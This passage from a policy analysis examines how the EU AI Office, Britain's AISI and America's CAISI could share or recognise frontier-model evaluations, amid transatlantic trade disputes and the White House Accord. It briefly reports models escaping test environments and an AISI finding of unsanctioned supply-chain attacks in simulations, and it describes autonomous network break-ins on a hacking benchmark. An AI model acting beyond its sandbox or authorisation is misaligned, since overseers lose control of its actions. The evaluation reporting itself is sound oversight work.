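| AISI's findings about a developer's model are confidential | Legal if the agreement with the developer requires it, otherwise a choice | AISI and the developer |
| The Commission cannot freely send company secrets to AISI or CAISI | Legal, under Article 78 | The developer, by consenting; the Commission only in part, through a confidentiality arrangement |
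| National agencies keep their findings | Often a choice, which EU law permits | The agency's government, and any foreign government that supplied the information |

Secrecy law can slow the exchange of test results and limit how the AI Office uses them, but it doesn't forbid the exchange. The EU has had a legal channel for exchanging classified information with the US since 2007 and with the UK since shortly after Brexit. The strictest legal barrier is the classification of the American benchmark, which affects only one government's tests of one type of capability.

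The barriers that come from choice rather than law may be harder to remove, because the EU can't remove most of them itself. The Commission can have its evaluators vetted and negotiate confidentiality terms with Britain, but it can't make the NSA willing to share findings with a body that regulates American companies. Even Britain, which has every clearance and secure channel that the AI Office might lack, temporarily lost early access in the autumn, apparently without any change in the law.

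## Whether transatlantic disputes over technology rules block recognition

The American government can legally share test results with the EU, but it may not want to. Since January 2025 the two have been in open dispute over European technology rules. An administration that considers those rules unfair has little reason to help the EU apply them, and the Commission might hesitate to rely on a testing body whose mandate is partly to oppose foreign regulation. But most of the dispute is about laws other than the AI Act.

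### The American position on foreign AI rules

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said he was troubled by reports that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept" this.

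Vance's European examples in that passage were the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said led some smaller firms to block European users. Neither has much to do with testing models. Vance also said that America wanted to be a partner to other countries, as long as international rules encouraged AI instead of strangling it. He was therefore rejecting a kind of regulation, and left room for cooperation on other terms.

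The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, though China did. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), Ursula von der Leyen replied that AI needs people's confidence.

Four months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The clause about guarding against burdensome foreign regulation is part of one of the six tasks the statement gives CAISI. The same task includes representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The other five tasks are about testing, voluntary standards and work with other American agencies. The statement doesn't mention the EU or the AI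 Act, and it doesn't forbid CAISI to share results with a foreign regulator.

CAISI could even cite this clause in favour of recognition. If the AI Office accepted a CAISI test, an American developer wouldn't have to pay for a second one, a cost that could fairly be called an unnecessary burden. CAISI would find it much harder to reconcile the clause with helping the Office investigate an American company.

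The US AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. In international bodies, it aims to promote approaches to AI governance that favour innovation and reflect American values, largely to counter Chinese influence, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The language was stronger by the India summit of February 2026, where Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, spoke about "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, which MeriTalk considers close to the administration's position.

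Washington has since persuaded all G20 members, including the EU, to endorse non-binding principles in favour of sector-specific rules and against new regulatory agencies. The EU already has such an agency, the AI Office, and continues to enforce the AI Act. Kratsios's appeal to sovereignty also makes it hard for the US to deny the EU the right to set AI policy in its own market.

### Trade threats over other European laws

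American retaliation has mostly concerned the DSA, digital taxes and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European services. It named SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies that it said had long enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral's inclusion as a possible target doesn't show that Washington was objecting to the AI Act.

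Fortune (2025) described the DMA and the DSA as the core of that dispute and reported that American officials regard both as protectionism aimed at successful American companies. The trade office also warned that it would treat other countries the same way if they adopted an "EU-style strategy", according to LexisNexis. The warning could apply to Britain, which has a digital tax and its own online safety law. A British government trying to protect AISI's access to American models might therefore hesitate to give the AI Office anything that could lead to a fine for an American company.

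In January 2026 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five European officials who had helped draft the DMA and the DSA, according to *The New Containment Doctrine*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS says the administration has also tried to put clauses against digital regulation into trade agreements with other countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia.

President Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices on 24 July 2026, the day after the EU fined Google €890 million over its app store and search engine. He complained of billions of dollars in unfair fines against Google, Apple and other American companies, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The investigation falls under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs and other penalties in response to unfair foreign practices. American lawmakers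 had asked for a Section 301 investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.

| Date | American action | European rules mainly at issue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | DSA and GDPR |
| December 2025 | Threat of fees or restrictions on European services | DMA, DSA and digital taxes |
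| January 2026 | Visa restrictions on five Europeans | DMA and DSA |
| July 2026 | Section 301 investigation | Fines on Google, Apple and others, chiefly under the DMA |

The fines Trump complained about in July can't have been imposed under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission had no power to issue fines under those rules until 2 August. Supporters of the investigation also concentrated on the DMA. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, named that law as its example of the discriminatory policies Europe had to end. American technology companies are divided over the law. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, called the December threat a betrayal of "little tech", because the DMA helps small American companies win customers from large ones.

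The US government has also objected to the AI Act directly. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission still published the Code three months later, and most of the leading American developers signed it. The drafters may, however, have softened some passages with American objections in mind.

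The AI Act, the DMA and the DSA are separate laws, but CEPA, another Washington think tank, notes that people in American politics often bundle them together. They also add digital taxes to the same complaint, although national governments set those, not the EU. The Commission can't repeal a French tax, so a dispute over one could harm cooperation on AI even if Washington had no complaint about the AI Act.

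The laws have also begun to overlap in Brussels. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so it falls under the strictest DSA rules as well as the AI Act. Uuk reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface argues that a developer's documentation under the AI Act can inform the risk assessment the DSA requires. She wants the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office to connect their work. This makes sense for a regulator, since both teams examine the same product. But if the AI Office passed evidence from an American test to colleagues who enforce the DSA, it would confirm the administration's suspicions about how Europe uses such evidence. Any agreement on sharing results would probably have to address such transfers.

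The AI Act may also have attracted less retaliation because the Commission has so far fined nobody under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. If the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg described in early December go ahead and end in large fines, the administration will have the same complaint about the AI Act that it has about the DMA.

### The EU's position and its changes to the AI Act

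The Commission has responded to these threats by saying that it regulates its own market and treats everyone in it alike. After the December threat, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU rules apply "equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU". But because most frontier developers are American, even a neutral law on frontier models will affect American companies more than European ones.

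Europeans also complain of unequal treatment. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 took a model off the European market "with absolutely no European say at all", as CEPS put it. CEPS also wants the EU to place obligations on platforms, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, that distribute open-weight models. It considers this the one tool that Europe has not yet used. Both platforms are based in the United States, so such obligations would very likely start another dispute with Washington.

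The EU has meanwhile weakened parts of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Some users of these systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027. The Next Web reports that the Commission agreed to the changes on competitiveness grounds, while the United States was increasingly treating European technology rules as a trade issue.

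The timing of the omnibus fits European worries at least as well as it fits American influence. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU technology rules in his report on competitiveness in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, after Vance's speech but a month before the trade office's threat.

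The parts of the Act that the omnibus left unchanged are better evidence of whether American pressure shaped it. For an American frontier developer, the most burdensome part of the Act is probably the set of duties for systemic-risk models, along with the Commission's power to examine those models and fine their developers. If the EU had written the omnibus mainly to please the US government, one would expect it to have eased those duties or limited that power. But the omnibus left the 2024 articles on documentation and evaluation unchanged, and the enforcement powers took effect on schedule six days after it entered into force. The delay for high-risk systems helped both American and European companies that sell them. American pressure may have made the changes easier to agree, but it doesn't seem to have determined their content.

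Foreign reactions may have more influence on what the EU does next. According to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to strengthen AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries didn't follow. The article also reports that fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation. A Commission that worries about acting alone might welcome foreign test results, because they would make its decisions look less peculiar to Europe. It might also avoid asking for them while it was likely to be refused.

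The EU publicly supports an effort to create an international monitor for AI safety, which Finland and Norway are leading and 20 more countries have joined, Uuk reports. Trump has called the idea of an existential risk from AI a "hoax". After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that a weaker Trump would make one more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss AI governance with Congress but expected it to take time. Congress could help modestly by changing CAISI's mandate when it writes the centre into law, though the president could veto the bill.

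### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI's president and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed for the companies. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

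The Accord has four layers, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, companies set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things. Fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports. Mascellino connects the clause about break-ins with recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

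Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the Accord has no legal force, while the same companies face fines if they break EU rules. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law over time might make sense.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the companies and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

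- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- also by 31 January, aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance

The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Even the board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an outsider had reached any conclusion about its models.

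| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Whether the company's controls work | The model itself, for systemic risks |
| When | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for results | Before release, with exceptions |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The AI Office, through the Model Report |
| Penalty for breaking promises | None in law | Fines under the AI Act if the company also breaks its legal duties |

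American practice is moving somewhat closer to the EU's, since both now require frontier developers to monitor dangerous capabilities and involve outsiders. The Accord may reach further than European law because its controls apply during training, when the AI Act does not regulate most research and testing. It also commits Meta, which refused to sign the Code, to some outside scrutiny. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the Accord's six companies.

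The Accord and the Code differ most in whom companies answer to. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the company's board, which decides what to do. Under the Code, the company must justify its decision to a regulator that can demand more evidence. The Accord therefore competes with the AI Act as a model for other governments, even if companies' daily work is similar under both.

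The agreement could also influence the AI Act indirectly. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods. If the largest developers agree on what good testing looks like, they will have a strong claim to define the state of the art in Europe too. The AI Office would need its own experts to show that a common practice was inadequate.

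*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the text in detail and mentions no role for foreign regulators. The stated purpose is to give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. The AI Office therefore has no part in the arrangement, but it may still benefit. If a company sells models in Europe, the Office can request its auditor's report under Article 91 of the AI Act when it needs the report to judge compliance. A developer could also use the same audit on both sides of the Atlantic if the auditor meets the Code's requirements for independent evaluators and tests the model as well as the controls. This could spare companies some duplicate work without requiring either government to recognise the other's assessment.

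### Technical contacts before and after 2025

The EU and the United States used to discuss such matters in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and senior officials created in 2021. At its meeting in April 2024, the AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute committed to a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and future trends, which was meant to encourage the exchange of scientific information. This was much less ambitious than the partnership the American institute had signed with its British counterpart that week.

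ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) counts the Council as a failure after "reams of meetings". ITIF wants a tougher trade policy and judges the Council mostly as a way to settle trade and regulatory disputes, so its verdict doesn't necessarily apply to the technical work. Scientists can still agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills when their governments are arguing about Google's app store.

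In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that his government was talking to the Commission about the DMA "really for the first time ever". The DMA is a competition law, so his remark is little evidence of what evaluators in the AI Office and CAISI discuss. They can also compare methods through the international network of AI safety institutes. Political leaders on both sides now seem to spend more of their public effort on trade disputes than on common tests. But cooperation was already limited in the 2024 dialogue, and recognition was not close before Trump took office.

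### Whether the disputes defeated an attempt

Evidence that politics blocked recognition would be a proposal by one side, a refusal by the other and a reason connected with the dispute. The trade threats, visa restrictions and investigation do not fit this description, because the US government was responding to fines, taxes and laws about online platforms, and nobody in those disputes had asked it to accept a test result. Trump's resistance to a global pact comes closer, because the EU asked for one and the United States did not agree. But common safety rules would bind US policy, whereas the AI Office could accept a CAISI test without changing any American rule.

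The disputes may still have discouraged people from proposing recognition. An official in Brussels who wanted to propose it in the summer of 2026 would have had to do so just after the Google fine, to an administration that was opening a trade investigation. Waiting would have been sensible. If officials delayed a proposal for this reason, the conflict did real harm, although a delay leaves little evidence and is different from a proposal failing for political reasons.

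The lack of recognition also has simpler explanations. The AI Office has not yet used its power to evaluate models, so it has had few if any assessments for the Americans to recognise. CAISI has been short of money and leaders. The United States and Britain have not formally accepted each other's results either, even though they tested models together in 2024, when relations were good. If close allies with similar institutes have not agreed to recognise each other's results, the EU's failure to reach such an agreement is weak evidence that trade disputes were responsible.

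ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 also counts against a strong version of the political explanation. It came less than two months after Trump announced the trade investigation. Anthropic was consulting the American government about who could use its Mythos models, so the administration presumably had a chance to object. Access for defensive use by a cybersecurity agency matters less than recognition by a regulator, but it suggests that Washington doesn't treat every contact between American developers and the EU as part of the trade dispute.

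However, the United States suspended its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain over unrelated trade matters, even though Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act for Washington to object to. Washington could hold up a formal agreement with the EU on test results in the same way, particularly if the agreement needed approval from trade officials. Working contacts between evaluators seem safer, since the partnership between AISI and CAISI survived the suspension.

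Political conflict therefore threatens some forms of cooperation more than others. US trade officials cannot stop the AI Office from reading a published CAISI report and giving it the weight it deserves. Sharing unpublished findings requires American consent, which is harder to get during a dispute. A mutual recognition agreement would require the administration to accept the AI Office as a legitimate judge of American models, at least in Europe. The administration's statements since the Paris summit make that unlikely for now.

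The possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better test than anything so far, because they would be about the AI Act itself and the Commission would be asking American companies for evidence that could lead to large fines. If the US government responded by telling CAISI or the developers to withhold test results from the AI Office, the EU would clearly have lost evidence because of the dispute.

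## What each side could use of the other's assessments today

Clearances, treaties and American consent matter only for results that a government or company withholds. When AISI publishes test results, the AI Office can read them the same day. On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, run on three OpenAI models. That report is a good case for judging how useful foreign assessments are to the Office under the present rules.

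### The Zero Energy test

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether a model can break into a well-protected organisation by itself. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, the network that Mythos Preview attacked in April, and no deliberately planted way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing it with the security firm SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

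| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | All 11 that finished | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of a successful run | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Nobody helped the models. They ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

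The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't mean someone with the public version could break into a real company.

The lack of defenders may have made a large difference. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a private firm that tests models' hacking skills, gives the model an average of 100 percent on individual network attack tasks but only 52 percent on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same on evasion, at 51 percent. If evasion here means avoiding detection, an alert security team might have stopped some of the attacks on Zero Energy.

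AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI launched it. The tests began on 10 November and took four days, according to Constantin. The October reports that Washington had restored AISI's access did not name any model AISI had received. GPT-6.2 Astra is one, but because it came from OpenAI, it is not evidence that AISI has access to Anthropic's models. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models in future.

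### Comparing the result with OpenAI's Model Report

The AI Office should be able to compare AISI's findings with OpenAI's Model Report, though perhaps not all of it yet. If the Office allowed OpenAI the longest possible delay, the full report on GPT-6.2 Astra would not be due until the second week of December. Until then, the Office might have an interim version with OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model but few test results. The Office should have had the full report on GPT-6 Astra since September.

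OpenAI and AISI agree about how capable the models are. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when told only the general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI said its own results supported the rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol was one level lower. Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra because it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

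The time each tester allowed could explain part of this difference. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took almost 43 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded a failure at least half the time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. The Office can use AISI's figures to check whether OpenAI's own tests ran long enough.

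AISI's report is less helpful on safeguards. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust against jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. Zero Energy can't confirm or refute this, but it makes the question more urgent, because anyone who gets round the safeguards can now use a model that is much better at hacking.

A published test can also oblige a company to revise its Model Report if the test undermines the company's justification for the release. The Code's examples include evidence that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. OpenAI could answer that AISI had confirmed its assessment. Another developer might find it harder to defend its report, even though AISI had not tested its model. If it had justified a release by tests against weakly defended networks,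 Zero Energy is arguably the kind of improvement in methods that should make it re-examine that justification.

### Asking OpenAI about it

The AI Office could cite AISI's report in a request for information under Article 91. It might ask OpenAI:

- whether its own tests included a network as well protected as Zero Energy
- how the version on sale differs from the one AISI tested
- how often the safeguards stop the model when a user sets it a similar task
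- when AISI told the company about the results, and whether they affected the release

AISI can ask OpenAI the same questions, but the company does not have to answer, whereas it risks a fine if it gives the AI Office a false or incomplete answer. A British test and a European request would therefore yield more information together than either would alone, and this would not require a prior agreement between the UK and the EU.

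### Using it to justify an evaluation

AISI's report could also help the Office justify its own examination of the model under Article 92. The Office doesn't seem to need an alert from the Act's scientific panel to begin one. According to the European Commission's text of the article, the Office's request for access must state a purpose and reasons, and a finding that a model on sale in Europe can break into a hardened network is about as strong a reason as it is likely to get.

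The Office could answer the questions that AISI left open by running a similar test with the safeguards on, or with people defending the network. It would gain little from repeating AISI's test exactly. The rules the European Commission adopted in July let the Office demand a minimum speed of access to the model, which matters when a single run can take two days.

A dozen successful runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost only about $2,000 at the median. The simulated network is the expensive part, so a copy of Zero Energy would be more useful to the AI Office than another report about it. AISI might be willing to lend one, because a test that the best models pass every time is less useful for measuring the next model. AISI would still want the copy kept secure, because a developer could train a model on a leaked test.

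The Commission could even try to appoint AISI as an independent expert to carry out the evaluation. The articles on appointing experts neither provide for nor exclude a foreign government's institute. AISI would have to declare its interests, and its agreements with developers might count against it. OpenAI could also object. AISI would probably decline, because the regulator it was working for might fine a company whose next model AISI hoped to receive.

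### Whether the test counts as external evaluation

OpenAI could also use AISI's report. The Code requires the company to have independent outsiders test a systemic-risk model before release, and OpenAI could name AISI as one of them.

AISI appears to be independent enough to qualify, since British taxpayers fund it. It depends on OpenAI for access to models, but so does every other outside evaluator. The Code also requires an evaluator to be a person or legal entity. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute is a research organisation inside a government department, so the department may have to count as the legal entity, which should be a formality.

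It is less clear that this particular test would be enough:

| What the Code asks for | What Zero Energy provides |
|---|---|
| External evaluation for each systemic risk | A test of hacking only |
| Enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most evaluations | Four days of testing, on a network AISI had already built |
| Evidence on whether the safeguards work | None, because they were off |
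| Results that are accurate and that others can reproduce | Consistent results, but with an error in the setup |

The four days are less of a problem than they look, because the Code's 20 days include time to design and prepare a test, which AISI had already done. The other gaps are more serious, because Zero Energy would at most meet part of the requirement for one risk, and OpenAI would need further tests for the rest. Some of those tests may also come from AISI, which examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release for a different report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

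If OpenAI relied on AISI in this way, it would have to explain in its Model Report why it chose the institute and what access it gave. The Code also lets the company arrange for an outside evaluator to send the details of that access directly to the AI Office. AISI could therefore give the AI Office this limited information without an agreement between the UK and the EU, if both AISI and OpenAI were willing.

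If the AI Office accepted AISI's work for this purpose, the British test would have some legal effect, because OpenAI would no longer need another outside evaluator to test the model. But the Office would only be accepting that a competent outsider had tested the model. It could still disagree with AISI about how dangerous the model was, or with OpenAI about whether to release it.

The Code's first draft gave the AI Office a more direct role, naming it among the experts who might test a systemic-risk model before release, as The Decoder reported. The final version doesn't give the Office this role. If it did, the Office might now have its own pre-release results to compare with AISI's.

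### The legal weight of a foreign finding

The Office can use a foreign government's test as evidence, but it has to judge for itself how reliable the test is. Neither Article 92 nor the Code's safety chapter gives such a test more weight than a good test by a university or a private firm.

The Code makes a small exception when companies list the risks their models might pose. They must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and any other initiative that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives as an example the international network of AI safety institutes, to which the EU, Britain and the United States all belong. If the Office endorsed the network, companies would have to consider its findings but would not have to agree with them. This would add little for hacking, which every signatory must already consider. It could be more useful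 for a danger that was not foreseen when the Code was written.

The scientific panel could also give a foreign finding more weight. If its members found AISI's report convincing and issued a formal alert, the Office would be acting on the judgement of the EU's own experts. A developer would then find it harder to complain that Britain was deciding how the EU enforced its own law.

Anyone relying on the report will want more detail than AISI can safely publish. A specialist would need full records of the runs to judge how much the setup error helped, but attackers could also learn from them what worked. OpenAI may not have these records, because the Code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. In that case, the AI Office couldn't get them through an information request to OpenAI and would have to ask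 AISI, which could refuse.

AISI would have some reason to hesitate. The Commission's rules treat anyone who volunteers documents for proceedings that could end in a fine as having agreed that the company may get access to them. Normally only named outside lawyers and technical experts, who are bound to secrecy, would see the unredacted records, and the Commission can withhold a document altogether in exceptional cases. The company's right to see the file also excludes confidential information from "other competent authorities", but it is unclear whether AISI counts as one, since it has no regulatory powers. The two bodies would be wise to settle this before AISI sends anything it has not already published.

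### What London and Washington could do with a European finding

Suppose the AI Office evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and found that they failed much more often in Polish and Greek than in English. Article 78 would limit what the Office could tell AISI or CAISI without OpenAI's consent. Both would probably learn the outcome anyway if the Commission publicly required OpenAI to fix the problem.

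AISI could then test more languages, warn the National Cyber Security Centre and ask OpenAI what it had changed. AISI couldn't make the company do anything. But British users might benefit even if the governments shared nothing, because a developer that fixes a safeguard for Europe has little reason to leave it broken elsewhere.

CAISI could check the finding and pass it to other American agencies through its taskforce. The United States does not license new models, so no American decision would depend on the finding. An auditor hired by OpenAI under the White House Accord could consider the finding, but would report to the company's board.

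The Commerce Department might still act on such a finding. The immediate cause of its June restrictions on Anthropic's models was a report by researchers at Amazon, so it evidently doesn't need a CAISI test first. A sufficiently alarming European report could lead to new export controls, and Europe might then lose access to the model its own regulator had examined. This is speculative, but the AI Office would have to consider it before sending Washington its worst results.

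CAISI also has political reasons for caution. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. CAISI's staff could quietly use a good European test to improve their own tests, but they would find it much harder to publicly endorse a European case against an American company.

For now, the AI Office has more to offer from the reports companies send it than from its own tests. It receives Model Reports from most of the leading American developers, while AISI sees only what each company chooses to show it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected companies' reports to give the Office "unique information" about how they manage risk. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, urged the Office to work closely with other jurisdictions while protecting trade secrets and security.

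Some of this would be useful even without company names. For instance, the Office might tell AISI that several developers expected their models to reach a new level of hacking ability within six months, and AISI could build a harder test in time. But with so few companies at the frontier, it may be easy to guess which ones the Office means, so it would have to keep such summaries fairly general.

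### The international network's joint tests

The AI Office and AISI have already tested models together in the international network of AI institutes, which began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This joint testing was not part of the bilateral programme that gave AISI and CAISI their early access.

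| Exercise | Subject | Members reported as taking part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Standard benchmarks, apparently the trial with Meta's Llama 3.1 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | All except the United States |
| July 2025 | Whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks | All except the United States |

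Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They also led the third, which tested agents, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise. The Office therefore had some experience of testing agents on hacking tasks more than a year before it could demand access to a model. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. On this evidence, the EU has done more joint testing with Britain than with the United States.

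The members aimed to improve their methods rather than to approve or reject particular models. The AI Security Institute describes the purpose as refining best practice for testing advanced AI. One difficulty is that two institutes may get the same score on an easy benchmark, such as those in the 2024 trial, and still learn very little.

Even with a good test, the two sides have to agree on many details before they can compare results, including the version of the model, its tools, the number of attempts, the time limit and the scoring rules. Zero Energy shows how much the time limit can matter. With a limit of 24 hours per run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded at least half the time and GPT-6 Astra at most half the time. Without the limit, both succeeded in every run that finished. An official who saw only the success rates with the limit might conclude that the newer model was far more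 dangerous, while one who saw only the rates without it might conclude that there was no difference.

The network has since concentrated on such questions and changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members and outside specialists reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests. Britain then became the network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In 2026 the members published a best-practice document.

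NIST notes that the San Diego consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. CAISI is therefore helping to develop methods that a European regulator can use, even though it has orders to resist burdensome foreign regulation. Methods are easier to share than findings because they contain no allegations against a company. They could also help the Office check developers' own work. The Code suggests that a company can show its results are reproducible by securely giving the Office its test data, code and environment. Office staff who already knew the methods could rerun such a test much faster.

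If the AI Office and AISI used common methods, the Office could also rely on AISI informally. It might leave the hardest hacking tests to AISI and use its own small team to study manipulation or risks to fundamental rights. This would require no signed agreement, and the Office could change its mind at any time. But it would have no results of its own from those tests if AISI lost access to a model again or made a mistake that nobody else could notice.

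Recognition would require more of both sides. The Office might have to defend in court a decision based on AISI's result, and AISI did not design Zero Energy for this purpose. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards and told readers not to apply the results to public use. Recognition would work only if the two bodies agreed, before a test, on the version, the safeguards and the records that AISI would hand over.
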